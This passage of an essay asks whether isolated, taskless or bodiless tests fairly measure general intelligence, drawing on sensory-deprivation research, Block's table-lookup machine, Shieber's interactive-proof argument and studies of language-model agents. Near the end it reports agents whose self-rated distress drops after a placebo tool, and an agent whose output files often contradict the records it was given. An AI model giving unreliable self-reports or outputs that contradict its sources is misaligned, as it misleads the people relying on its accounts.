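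For complex tasks, however, researchers had found only the falling side of the curve. Suedfeld and Landon (1972), in *Complex cognitive performance and sensory deprivation*, found the rising side by adding a control group of 17 men who did not expect to undergo deprivation. This implies that ordinary control subjects, who think they may soon be shut in a dark room, are aroused enough to do unusually well on complex tasks. A study that compares isolated people only with such controls will exaggerate how far isolation lowers performance below its everyday level.

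In *Effects of Reduced Stimulation on Divergent and Convergent Thinking*, Suedfeld, Ballard and Landon (1983) separated the effect of confinement from that of darkness and silence. Ten volunteers spent 24 hours in a dark, silent chamber, and ten spent 24 hours confined with normal stimulation. The first group did somewhat worse on tests of divergent thinking, which ask for many answers to an open question, but the drop was much smaller than the early literature had suggested. Results on difficult problems with a single right answer did not show the same pattern, and Suedfeld and colleagues concluded that a task's complexity matters more than its difficulty.

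Early procedures also frightened people. *Suedfeld's Research Involving Extreme & Unusual Environments*, a University of British Columbia summary of his work, mentions the "panic button" that experimenters gave subjects, which led them to expect a bad reaction. Experimenters also restricted movement, which is stressful even without darkness. Many people now pay to float in dark tanks because they find it relaxing. The summary also credits isolation with better scores on some creativity tests, which is hard to reconcile with the 1983 results.

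In 1964, Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe tested whether expectation contributes to the signs of sensory deprivation. They left two groups of men alone for four hours in the same ordinary, lit room, with no sensory deprivation. One group had signed a release form, seen a tray of emergency medical supplies and received a panic button, while the other group were told they were controls. The first group showed more of the usual signs of sensory deprivation.

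Expectation cannot explain every effect, since Zubek notes that neither the McGill students nor the experimenters had expected hallucinations. Harper (1973), in *Changes in Critical Flicker Frequency During One Week of Binocular Deprivation*, writes that either confinement or sensory restriction alone could produce many of the classic effects, whereas a lack of company made little difference. People in confinement may also adapt. In *The Impact of Confined and Small-Space Environments on Human Emotions*, a study of 24 people in an isolation room, accuracy on a working-memory test fell by 13%. On a card-sorting test with changing rules, errors from persisting with an old rule rose by 20% early on but fell by 10% later.

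Stress and expectation probably inflated the early results greatly. They are less likely to explain the whole decline on complex and open-ended tasks, because Suedfeld and colleagues still found some decline when they compared their subjects with people who were also confined.

### Which abilities fall

The kind of isolation makes a large difference. Zubek and colleagues gave the same tests to people after seven days of each kind. Under diffuse light and constant noise, scores fell on six kinds of test, including arithmetic problems, abstract reasoning and spatial visualisation. In darkness and silence, only memory for nonsense syllables got worse. Patternless input did more harm than almost no input, so a bare white room might be worse for thinking than the tank. The comparison is loose, though, because a person in a white room can walk around.

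| Ability | Effect of isolation on adults |
|---|---|
| Digit span | No significant change in most studies |
| Vigilance | Better during four days in the dark |
| Rote learning | Unchanged or better, apart from nonsense syllables in one study |
| Memory for meaningful material | Better, with a peak after about 24 hours in one study |
| Arithmetic and abstract reasoning | Worse after seven days of diffuse light and noise, but not after seven days in the dark |
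| Storytelling and divergent thinking | Worse after a day in the dark |
| Work on one's own problems | Harder, by people's own accounts |

The premise that a capable human would also fail is therefore too strong for most tests of this kind. People do somewhat worse on complex or open-ended tasks, but they still do them. In the previous section's invented example, only 10% of capable systems could pass the isolated test. Healthy adults taking a spoken test in a dark room are probably closer to the alternative case, in which 80% pass and a failure is still good evidence.

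In most AI benchmarks, a tester asks questions that have definite answers. People in isolation answer such questions fairly well, so these experiments give little reason to excuse a model's failure on them. Isolation is a more plausible excuse when nobody sets a task, or when the task requires information that isolation removes.

### Deprivation during development

The students, soldiers and actors had all grown up normally before they were isolated. In *Effects of enriched and restricted early environments on the learning ability*, Cooper and Zubek (1958) studied deprivation early in life. They used two strains of rat, "bright" and "dull", which earlier researchers had bred for good or poor performance in mazes. Some young rats of each strain grew up in nearly empty cages, and others in cages with objects such as ramps, tunnels and swings. Cooper and Zubek then counted the rats' errors in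 a series of mazes and compared them with those of rats from normal laboratory cages.

| Early environment | Errors, bright rats | Errors, dull rats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 169.7 | 169.5 | −0.2 |
| Normal | 117.0 | 164.0 | 47.0 |
| Enriched | 111.2 | 119.7 | 8.5 |

After a normal upbringing, the dull rats made 47 more errors than the bright ones. A restricted upbringing removed the difference, almost entirely because the bright rats did worse. An enriched upbringing nearly removed it because the dull rats did better. A tester who saw only the restricted rats would conclude that the two strains were equally good at learning, and would misjudge how well they could have learned after a different upbringing.

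But the tester would be right about the rats as they were, since nothing in the test was hiding a good maze-learner.

The enriched rats' results cast doubt on the claim that richer conditions always give a fairer comparison. Their scores showed the difference between the strains almost as poorly as the restricted rats' scores did. Enrichment may have made the dull rats nearly equal to the bright ones, or the mazes may have been too easy to separate good learners. Deprivation also does not always hurt the weak most. Restriction lowered the bright rats' scores by about 53 points and the dull rats' by fewer than six, whereas side demands in a test tended to hurt small language models most.

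Depriving children for an experiment would be unethical, so the Bucharest Early Intervention Project studied what happened when some children were removed from deprivation. It worked in Romania, where many abandoned children lived in institutions with few carers and little individual attention. The project randomly assigned 136 children, aged between about six months and two and a half years, either to remain in institutional care or to move to foster families that it recruited and supported. It also followed local children who had never lived in an institution. *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (2007), by Charles Nelson, Charles Zeanah, Nathan Fox and colleagues, reports the main results.

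The children took a test of mental development at 42 months and an IQ test at 54 months. Children in general average about 100 on both.

| Group | Score at 42 months | IQ at 54 months |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to institutional care | 77.1 | 73.3 |
| Assigned to foster care | 85.7 | 81.0 |
| Never in an institution | 103.4 | 109.3 |

Foster care raised scores by about eight points at both ages. Because the children who moved were chosen at random, the gain is good evidence that the institutions had held back their development. The gain probably understates the harm, since some children in the institutional group later went to live with families and the researchers still counted them in their original group. In a follow-up at age 18, the foster-care group scored about nine points higher.

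Foster care did not close the gap with children who had never been in an institution. Children who moved to foster care before 18 months scored about 94 on average at 42 months, while those who moved after 24 months scored about 80. This suggests that early placement matters, although the age at which each child moved was not random. The children who were never in an institution also differed in family background and perhaps in health, so deprivation may not explain all of the remaining gap.

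These children could see, hear and touch things, so the project provides little evidence about sensory deprivation itself. They lacked regular conversation, play and a stable relationship with an adult. As with the restricted rats, their low scores probably reflected a real loss of ability rather than poor test conditions.

### The limits of the human analogy

Most of the harm in the adult experiments seems to come from boredom, stress, and changes in arousal and sleep, which have no clear counterpart in language models. A person who waits four days in a cubicle becomes restless and tired, but an ordinary language model's parameters do not change while it waits for a prompt, so it starts from the same state whenever the prompt arrives. Some people have proposed running deprivation protocols on machines, but the human results do not predict how the machines would perform. An agent that works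 for days and keeps adding to its own notes does change, and its performance may decline, though probably for different reasons than the soldiers' did.

The differences between humans and machines also weaken the case for isolated tests. A machine without an adult's lifetime of experience might depend much more on what it receives during the test, so human resilience to isolation does not guarantee that the machine would keep its abilities under the same restriction.

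Brain growth is an equally uncertain guide. A child's brain develops once, on a biological schedule, but an engineer can retrain a network, add new data or start over. Even so, something like a sensitive period can appear in machines. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained image classifiers on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones. If the blurred period lasted too long, the networks never became as accurate as those that had seen sharp pictures from the start. This closely resembles what happens to a child with untreated cataracts, but the finding is limited to one kind of network and one training method.

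The effect of missing information carries over from humans to machines, but excusing a machine's failure on any other grounds requires evidence from machines.

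## Leaving a system without input or a task

Even in a dark, silent cubicle, a person can feel the bed and has a lifetime of memories. About a thousand years ago, the Persian philosopher Ibn Sina (Avicenna) imagined a person with no sensations or memories. This person comes into existence fully formed, floating in air too still to feel, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that none touches another. Ibn Sina argued that this "floating man" would not know he had arms, a heart or a brain, but would still affirm his own existence.

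Ibn Sina's floating man thought experiment matters for isolated testing because it suggests that self-awareness needs no sensation. The support for this claim is introspective, since readers have to imagine themselves in the air and judge what they would know. Ibn Sina drew the stronger conclusion that the soul is immaterial. This does not follow, because self-awareness could depend on a brain that the floating man knows nothing about, as the historian of philosophy Peter Adamson has objected.

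A tester watching Ibn Sina's floating man would see only a body hanging in the air. The tester could ask the man whether he exists, but the question would be an input, and he has had no chance to learn a language. Ibn Sina also assumes that the man's mind is fully developed, which is what a tester would be trying to find out. If Ibn Sina is right, a mind can be present when there is nothing to observe, so silence in isolation is poor evidence that a mind is absent.

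### Recordings and tables

A system that does produce something in isolation raises another difficulty. Suppose that a program is deterministic, meaning that its current state fixes both its output and its next state. If $s_t$ is its state at step $t$ and $o_t$ is its output, then

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t), \qquad o_t=g(s_t)$$

Neither equation has a term for input. The program can therefore produce only one sequence of outputs from a given starting state, and a recording of that sequence would match it at every step. If the output were a brilliant essay, the tester could not tell whether it was composed during the test or years earlier.

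Most language models choose their words partly at random, but this hardly helps, because the tester still sees one output per run, and a recording of an earlier run would look just as good. The tester could start the program from several different states, but the choice of state would be an input.

When a system receives no input at all, even success is weak evidence of capability, because a program that only plays back a recording would always succeed without having the capability being tested. The tester would have to know the program's history well enough to rule out a recording.

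Intelligence is much harder to fake when a tester can ask questions. If the tester asks 20 questions and chooses each from 1,000 possibilities, there are $1000^{20}=10^{60}$ possible sequences. When the right answer can depend on everything said before, a stored table of answers needs an entry for every sequence, which is billions of times more entries than there are atoms in the Earth. If each answer depended only on the current question, 1,000 entries would be enough, and an exam with 20 questions known in advance needs only 20. A published exam is therefore almost as easy to fake from storage as a monologue, because the tester can't ask follow-up questions.

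In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a table. A typist can produce only a finite number of different texts in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is also finite. Programmers go through them all and store those in which one side always replies sensibly. When the tester types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the tester's reply, it looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. The machine would talk sensibly for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking.

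Block was attacking the idea that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. He chose the word "capacity" because an intelligent person who is paralysed, or a brain kept alive in a vat, still has it but lacks the means to reply. This fits the objection to isolated tests that a system may show nothing and still be intelligent. But the table machine shows that good replies don't prove intelligence either, and Block holds that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

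One objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block considers a rough estimate of $10^{1500}$ conversations for an hour-long test, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a definition fails if a counterexample is logically possible, even if nobody can build it. This is a fair point about definitions, but it gives testers little reason to worry about the machines they actually test.

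McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether the machine is unintelligent. If scientists had a program that modelled a human mind, software could convert it into a table that gives the same replies, much as programmers store the results of a slow calculation to save time. Nobody would have thought up the replies in advance, and McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour is enough to show its lack of intelligence, without appeal to its inner processes. McDermott's argument weakens the comparison with a toaster but does not make the tester's work easier, because a table made by software and one written by Aunt Bertha's relatives could hold the same conversation.

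### Questioning as proof

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) grants that Block's machine is logically possible and asks how long a real one could withstand questioning. He compares the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation, to an interactive proof, in which a prover convinces a verifier of something by answering unpredictable questions.

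In one example, the prover claims that two large networks of dots and lines have different patterns of connections. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one network, rearranges its dots and asks the prover which one it was. If the patterns differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Repeating the test can make the verifier's chance of error as small as needed, though never zero.

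Shieber applies the same reasoning to conversation. Suppose that a system counts as having a general capacity to converse if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. A tester picks $k$ of these at random, and the system does well in more than three quarters of them. The probability that a system without the capacity would do this well is

$$P(\text{false positive}) < e^{-k/16}$$

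For 100 conversations this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in $10^{27}$.

A system that relied on a table of replies would need entries for a large share of all possible conversations, and the number of these grows exponentially with their length. Shieber estimates, generously, that the universe could store no more than $10^{200}$ bits. A table of that size could cover only about 670 bits of conversation. English carries roughly five bits per word, so the table would run out after about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. A conversation of about 800 words would exceed even a table of $10^{1200}$ bits.

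A later calculation in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) allowed for the time signals take to cross such an enormous store, which cut the limit from about 37 seconds to about 27. For a machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density, the limit would be less than six seconds.

A system that produces output without receiving input could be playing a recording, since an hour of output needs only an hour of tape. Storing replies to every possible series of questions would take far more space, so a minute of free questioning can rule out stored output in a way that no length of silent observation can.

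Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, and leaves open whether other arguments show that an unintelligent system could pass. His calculation excludes a machine that has memorised everything, but not one that combines a smaller store with tricks. Block suggests such a hybrid and points out that it need not be perfect, since people also misread sentences and get bored. He cites a program of about 200 lines by Joseph Weizenbaum, which fooled people in short conversations by picking out words such as "father" and replying with stock questions about them. A language model is a harder case, because it can repeat some answers from its training data and work out others, and Shieber's limit does not show how much it does of each.

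The tester's choice of questions matters too. Shieber warns of the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to subjects that the program handles well. The transcript looks impressive but gives little evidence of how the program would handle other subjects.

Shieber also gives a six-line program that can pass two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other. Both judges have an intelligent conversation, and the program contributes nothing. A tester therefore has good reason to cut a system off from anyone who might supply its answers. But if the system is also cut off from the tester, the tester can't ask the questions that would expose a recording.

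### Wolfson's deprivation test

One proposal does remove the questions. Wolfson (2023), in *Suffering Toasters*, objects that existing tests depend on whether a human judge is willing to call a machine intelligent. Wolfson would instead compare the machine with itself before and after sensory deprivation:

1. Obtain the machine's consent.
2. Measure how well it does its normal work, for example its speed and accuracy.
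3. Disconnect all the sensors that face the outside world and leave the machine in a temperature-controlled room for a set time.
4. Reconnect the sensors, repeat the measurements immediately and look for a decline.
5. Keep testing to see whether the machine recovers.

To pass, the machine must show distress and deteriorate during the isolation, perform worse just afterwards and then gradually recover. An identical machine must follow the same overall course but differ in the details. The machine must not have been programmed to display these symptoms.

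Wolfson's example is a self-driving car whose makers claim it is self-aware. The tester blocks its cameras, disables its gyroscopes and feeds noise into its radar. Wolfson bases the length of the test on the car's reaction time. A human reaction takes about a quarter of a second, so a day contains roughly 350,000 of them. A "day" for the car is therefore 350,000 of its own reaction times, and the test should last several such days. If the car reacted in a twentieth of a second, its day would last just under five hours.

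The test is relevant to intelligence only if intelligence requires self-awareness. Wolfson bases this requirement on the ordinary idea of intelligence and on Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". But Descartes argued that whoever thinks can be certain of existing, which does not show that solving problems requires self-awareness. Self-awareness may help a general intelligence, but it is not part of the definition used here. Even if Wolfson is right, a pass shows only that the machine meets one requirement of intelligence, since a self-aware machine might still be very bad at learning.

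Wolfson also claims that only self-aware organisms cannot endure long sensory deprivation, and relies on the early McGill reports of severe breakdown. Later experiments found much milder effects. Many people would therefore probably fail the test by enduring the deprivation. Ibn Sina would expect the floating man to fail too, since he held that self-awareness is continuous and does not depend on the senses.

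False positives are also easy to imagine. Ordinary software can drift, although Wolfson expects a machine without a mind to remain stable. A self-driving car that estimates its position from noisy signals may accumulate errors while its sensors are blocked, issue repeated warnings, and drive badly after reconnection until it has re-established its position. Random noise would make an identical car behave slightly differently. Such a car could meet all of Wolfson's conditions without being aware of anything. The ban on programmed symptoms would not exclude it, because nobody wrote its software to imitate distress.

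A language model would fail the test even if it were self-aware whenever it was running, because waiting for a prompt does not change it. A fully deterministic machine would also fail, because the test requires identical copies to give different results. Wolfson acknowledges that it is unclear whether humans meet this requirement, since even identical twins are not the same system with the same starting point.

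If a model does report distress, the report may be unreliable. In his lecture *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, Stefan Szeider (2026) describes an experiment in which four models had to submit data to a checker that always found a new reason to reject it. None of the 80 runs succeeded. With each action, the models rated how unpleasant the situation was from 1 to 7, and the ratings climbed as the failures continued. Some runs included a tool described as clearing the system's buffers and restoring its balance, though it only returned a reassuring message. Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after its use, whereas a neutral status check had little effect. Szeider notes that the message might have changed something real inside the models, like a placebo in people, or only made a calmer report more fitting. Either way, the ratings fell while the task was still impossible.

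The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a test in which the tester can still ask questions, which Wolfson's procedure rules out during the isolation. Developers deny an AI access to much of the internet and see whether it starts to discuss its own experience as people do. *Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation* (2025) points out that withholding the philosophy, science and literature that mention consciousness might leave the system without a rich enough vocabulary.

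Wolfson sees no ethical way to run the deprivation test on a sentient machine. Asking for consent might not solve this, because a machine with the awareness of a small child could not meaningfully consent.

### Agents without a task

Researchers have also left language models running with a little input but no task. The best-known experiment, Szeider's *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the model wrote itself a note that became its input for the next. It could store and search memories and message a human operator, who replied only when asked. It could not browse the web or run code.

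Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs the model gave itself a project and worked on it ("systematic production"). In four it designed experiments on its own behaviour ("methodological self-inquiry"), and in the other seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature ("recursive conceptualization").

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
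| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In one run, o3 started from how ants follow chemical trails to food. It proposed an algorithm with "negative" trails that mark bad routes, analysed a small case mathematically and wrote a program to test the idea. It could not run the program, so it worked through the code step by step and found four bugs. In another run, Gemini predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator. Instead, it began by reading its notes about itself, and it recorded that the prediction had failed.

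These results count against the idea that a capable system can do nothing in a bare environment. But the conditions were much milder than the tank. The environment was almost empty, but the models were not deprived of input, since they had instructions, memory and occasional replies, as well as everything they had learned in training. The prompt also described the model as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so a model that explored was partly following an instruction.

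The similarity between each model's runs is weaker evidence of stable behaviour than it seems, because Szeider ran the models with little or no randomness in their choice of words. Even so, Grok 4 showed all three patterns at the lowest randomness setting. Three runs per model are also too few to show how often each model would follow each pattern.

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), a much larger successor, gave agents four sets of files modelled on public services, such as a hospital planning its staffing and a city dividing up a budget. The files contained unresolved problems that an agent could find and fix. Ten models completed 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns. Three of the four prompts let the agent choose what to do, including one that read "Do what you want." The fourth was a request for a short summary of the files.

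| | Open prompts | Summary task |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that read the main records | 96.9% | 50.0% |
| Runs that produced a file or a self-chosen task | 18.7% | 86.0% |

In about 80% of runs under the open prompts, the agent wrote no file and continued until it reached the turn or time limit. Across all the prompts, the agent used more than a quarter of its turns to reread files.

Kozachek and Srivastava compared these results with 1,000 earlier runs in which the same models had no such records. In those runs 16.0% produced something, which is not significantly different from the 18.7% with records. If an empty environment had been holding the agents back, filling it should have helped more. The lack of a task made a far larger difference. Agents also said they needed an instruction in 32.4% of open-ended runs in the filled environment, compared with 1.2% in the empty one.

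This resembles Goldberger's suggestion about the effect of an outside task on isolated people. The causes probably differ, since developers train language models to follow instructions. But in both cases, a tester who sets no task learns little about what the subject could do with one. In Gignac and Szodorai's terms, such a test comes closer to measuring usual behaviour than maximal capacity. Completing the easy summary task shows that the agents could produce a file, but not that they could have solved the problems in the records.

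The share of open-ended runs that produced something also varied widely by model, from 0% for Gemma-3-12B to 90% for Apertus-8B, although much of what Apertus wrote was generic filler. Most of the ten models were small or fairly old. In a further test, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4, and the prompt was "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." The other nine models worked on one of the unresolved problems in only 3.1% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 87%, so idleness is not a fixed feature of language models. However, 35% of its runs produced a file that contradicted the records.

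An agent that must invent its own tasks can fall back on familiar ones or repeat itself. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a model with four billion parameters a file for long-term memory and told it to set itself tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs to detect perfect squares, all common exercises in training data. It explored its surroundings only if the prompt encouraged this, and then often got stuck rereading the same files. Sometimes it failed to record a finished task and set itself the same one again. Storing each task with the action and the outcome produced more variety.

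The same agent reliably followed long, detailed instructions, so it could carry out tasks even though it chose them poorly. Nachkov and colleagues suspect that the model was never trained to generate tasks, and propose training agents to explore and choose goals. If they are right, the weakness is real but comes from the system's training, and a richer test environment alone would not remove it.

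A system that could reach almost any goal people gave it would satisfy the definition of general intelligence used here, even if it sat idle when nobody gave it one. Someone who thinks a general intelligence must also find worthwhile goals for itself will count that idleness as a failure, but they would need to test for it in a place where there is something worthwhile to do.

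## Whether general intelligence needs a body

The agents in Szeider's experiment had instructions, memory and an operator to write to, but no body. Some researchers think that this alone prevents a system from being generally intelligent, and others think it only prevents the system from proving it. Three separate claims are involved:

- Definition: a body is part of what general intelligence is.
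- Development: a system needs a body to acquire general intelligence.
- Demonstration: a system needs a body to show that it has general intelligence.

Only the claims about definition and demonstration bear directly on whether a bodiless test is fair. If a body is part of general intelligence, a written exam leaves out part of what it should measure. If a system needs a body to demonstrate its intelligence, even a perfect score on the exam would not establish that it is generally intelligent. The claim that a system needs a body to develop general intelligence concerns its past. If that claim is true, a model that has never had a body lacks general intelligence, and a failing score on a written exam is accurate. The claim gives no reason to expect that a model trained in a robot would lose what it had learned when tested without one.

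People who argue that general intelligence needs a body mostly think that written tests are too easy, so successes on them should not count. This differs from the objection raised by people who mention the deprivation tank, who think that isolated tests are too hard for failures to count. Arguments for a body seldom excuse a failure, since a model that cannot solve an equation is unlikely to solve it if given a body.

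### What counts as a body

For Tan and Jaiswal, a body can be virtual or physical. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop about neuroscience and AI, also accept simulated bodies, but they require constant feedback between the system and its surroundings, a body with physical constraints and an identity that lasts through time. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position: A Call for Embodied AI*, use a much broader definition that includes anything that perceives its environment, learns from it, adapts to it and influences it. Their examples include an intelligent router that manages traffic in a telecommunications network.

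The claim that general intelligence needs feedback is more plausible than the claim that it needs a body. But a software agent already gets feedback when it edits a program, runs it and reads the error message. If general intelligence does need feedback, that counts against exams in which the system can't try anything out, but not against tests in which it works on a computer. Only a need for embodiment, meaning a physical or simulated body, would count against both.

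### Words and the things they stand for

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry explains unfamiliar characters with other unfamiliar characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. Harnad's solution is to connect a basic set of words to objects through the senses. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes by sight can then be told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise the first one they see.

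A language model trained only on text is in a similar position to the person with the dictionary. Tan and Jaiswal add that sentences leave out most of the situation they describe. "Pork belly can be eaten" holds only if the meat is clean and cooked and the eater has no allergy or religious objection. They also argue that any explanation of which bananas are ripe enough to eat must eventually rest on people having eaten bananas of a similar colour without harm.

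The philosopher David Chalmers disputes the general form of this argument in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023). He argues that "pure thinkers", beings that cannot sense anything, are possible in principle, although what they could think about would be significantly limited. Such a being would presumably find it easier to think about numbers than about the taste of a banana. Chalmers concludes that language models' lack of senses does not prove that they can't think, but he does not argue that they do.

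Harnad's problem is a better reason to add senses than to add limbs, since a model connected to a camera can associate the word "zebra" with zebras even if it can't walk up to one. The problem is also about meaning, whereas general intelligence is defined here as an ability to learn and to reach goals. A system that reached its goals as well as people do would still meet that definition even if its words meant nothing to it in Harnad's sense. In the banana example, a lack of grounding would matter in practice, because a model can learn from text which colours people found edible but needs some kind of sensor to judge the banana on the table.

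### Whether movement is part of intelligence

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a 2026 commentary in Nature that some AI systems are already generally intelligent. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises the commentary. Chen and colleagues think critics often demand more of machines than of people, for example by requiring a body. They argue that people would call a bodiless alien intelligent if it answered their questions by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. They conclude that something can be generally intelligent without being able to move.

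Daniel Story objected in a comment that this does not fit their own starting point, a common definition of artificial general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. If controlling one's movements is among those tasks, the alien may be intelligent without being generally intelligent in that sense. Another commenter, Will Conner, thought they had misunderstood their opponents, who need not care about human bodies. On Conner's reading, the serious claim is that a general intelligence must receive feedback from its environment and adapt to it. An alien on the radio gets some feedback from people's replies.

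Tan and Jaiswal argue against treating movement as part of robotics and not of general intelligence. The same reasoning, they say, would also exclude vision and language, leaving only abstract reasoning. Decades of early AI research showed how much of the difficulty such abstractions leave out. Even planning a route requires knowing whether the ceiling is high enough and the floor strong enough.

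No clean line separates thinking from dealing with physical things, but this does not make a body a requirement for general intelligence. It comes in degrees, and a system that could do nothing in any physical environment would be less general than an otherwise equal system that could act in one. This difference depends on the ability to use a body, which a system can have without currently having a body, just as a pianist without a piano still knows how to play.

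Current language models can control a body without having one of their own. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, suggests that AI agents may soon be able to operate any physical robot, though with long delays between commands, as they can already operate digital tools. A tester who thinks physical ability matters can therefore give a system a robot to operate during the test.

### People with severe paralysis

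Chen and colleagues also mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated for much of his life almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Nobody thought this made him less intelligent. After a stroke in 1995, the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby could move little more than his left eyelid, and he dictated a memoir by blinking when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the right letter.

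Both men show that a person can have general intelligence, and convince others of it, without being able to walk or handle objects. Communicating a few words at a time was enough, and readers of Bauby's book could recognize his intelligence without seeing him do a physical task. This is good evidence against a strict version of the claim about demonstration.

The evidence that intelligence can develop without a body is much weaker. Hawking was 21 when doctors diagnosed his disease, and Bauby was in his forties when he had his stroke. Each had spent his childhood walking, touching and playing, and could still see and hear afterwards. Conner similarly objects that Hawking was an embodied human being and not at all like a brain in a vat.

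Children whose muscles are weak from early life are a better test. In *Intelligence and cognitive function in children and adolescents with spinal muscular atrophy* (2002), von Gontard and colleagues found normal intelligence in children and adolescents with this inherited disease, which causes such weakness. So a child does not seem to need normal strength and movement to develop normal intelligence. But these children could still see, hear and feel, and other people could move them and bring them things. No human case comes close to a mind that developed without a body or senses.

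The philosopher Tim Maudlin also objected, in the comments on Daily Nous, that people judge one another's intelligence partly from background knowledge. When a person answers a hard question without secretly using a phone, listeners have good reason to think that a human brain produced the answer in roughly the way their own would. They lack that reason with a computer, so Maudlin denies that treating the same words differently when they come from a machine is mere bias. His point about evidence is sound, but it does not specifically support giving the machine a body. Shieber argued that unpredictable questions can rule out a stored answer, and a robot could also be playing back stored movements.

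### Learning without a body

Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for creating generally intelligent agents. Their main reason is that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent, humans and other animals, have bodies. They also point to the evolutionary continuity between complex behaviour in humans and in animals such as chimpanzees. They allow that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, but suggest that "actual" general intelligence may depend on having a body.

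Known examples are weak evidence that general intelligence needs a body, because they all came from evolution. They also all have cells and need food, yet few people think that an artificial system must eat. Distinguishing simulated from actual intelligence would also require a test that tells them apart. If a system learns new tasks and reaches its goals, it is unclear what it would lack if its intelligence were only simulated.

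Paolo and colleagues rely partly on an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963), who put pairs of kittens in a carousel. One kitten moved the carousel by walking, while the other rode in it and received nearly the same visual input. Only the kitten that walked developed normal visual behaviour. The experiment shows that a kitten needs to move itself to learn to guide its movements by sight, but not that the other kitten was worse at learning in general. The question of whether acting on the world teaches things that watching cannot also arises for systems without bodies.

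Pothos and Widdows argue that the most distinctive human accomplishments, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories, depend on language together with invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness. They attribute the current limitations of chatbots to a lack of embodiment and an apparent lack of awareness.

A recent mathematical proof is hard to reconcile with the view that general intelligence needs a body. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's language model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the proof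 consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks.

The proof is strong evidence that a system without a body can do abstract reasoning of the most difficult kind, because mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years. Claude did not do the work alone, since Alpöge guided the approach. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and Alpöge's having a body can hardly explain Claude's progress at that stage.

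A defender of embodiment could reply that Claude learned from text written by people with bodies. Human ideas of number and space may have started with counting on fingers and walking around, and a model that reads about them benefits from that experience secondhand. This may well be true, but it would mean only that someone once needed a body, not that the system itself did. People also learn most of what they know about distant countries or the inside of the Sun from others.

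A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be much weaker evidence of a system's other abilities than of its mathematical ability, since the same system could be unable to pick up a plate. Mathematics suits a system without a body unusually well, because a computer can check every step of a proof and the work doesn't depend on physical surroundings.

### Tests that require a body

Harnad proposed adding physical skills to Turing's written test. His Total Turing Test, which he discusses in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), requires a candidate to do everything people can do in the world of objects and people, well enough that people can't tell it from a person.

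Harnad accepted that written messages might be enough to convince people that a pen pal had a mind. However, he suspected that a system would need to be able to deal with physical objects to write such good letters, even if nobody tested that ability. His suspicion is now less likely to be right, since language models learned to converse fluently before they could do much with a robot. His Total Turing Test, which also tests physical abilities, is too strict as a test of general intelligence, because Stephen Hawking would fail it if it were applied literally.

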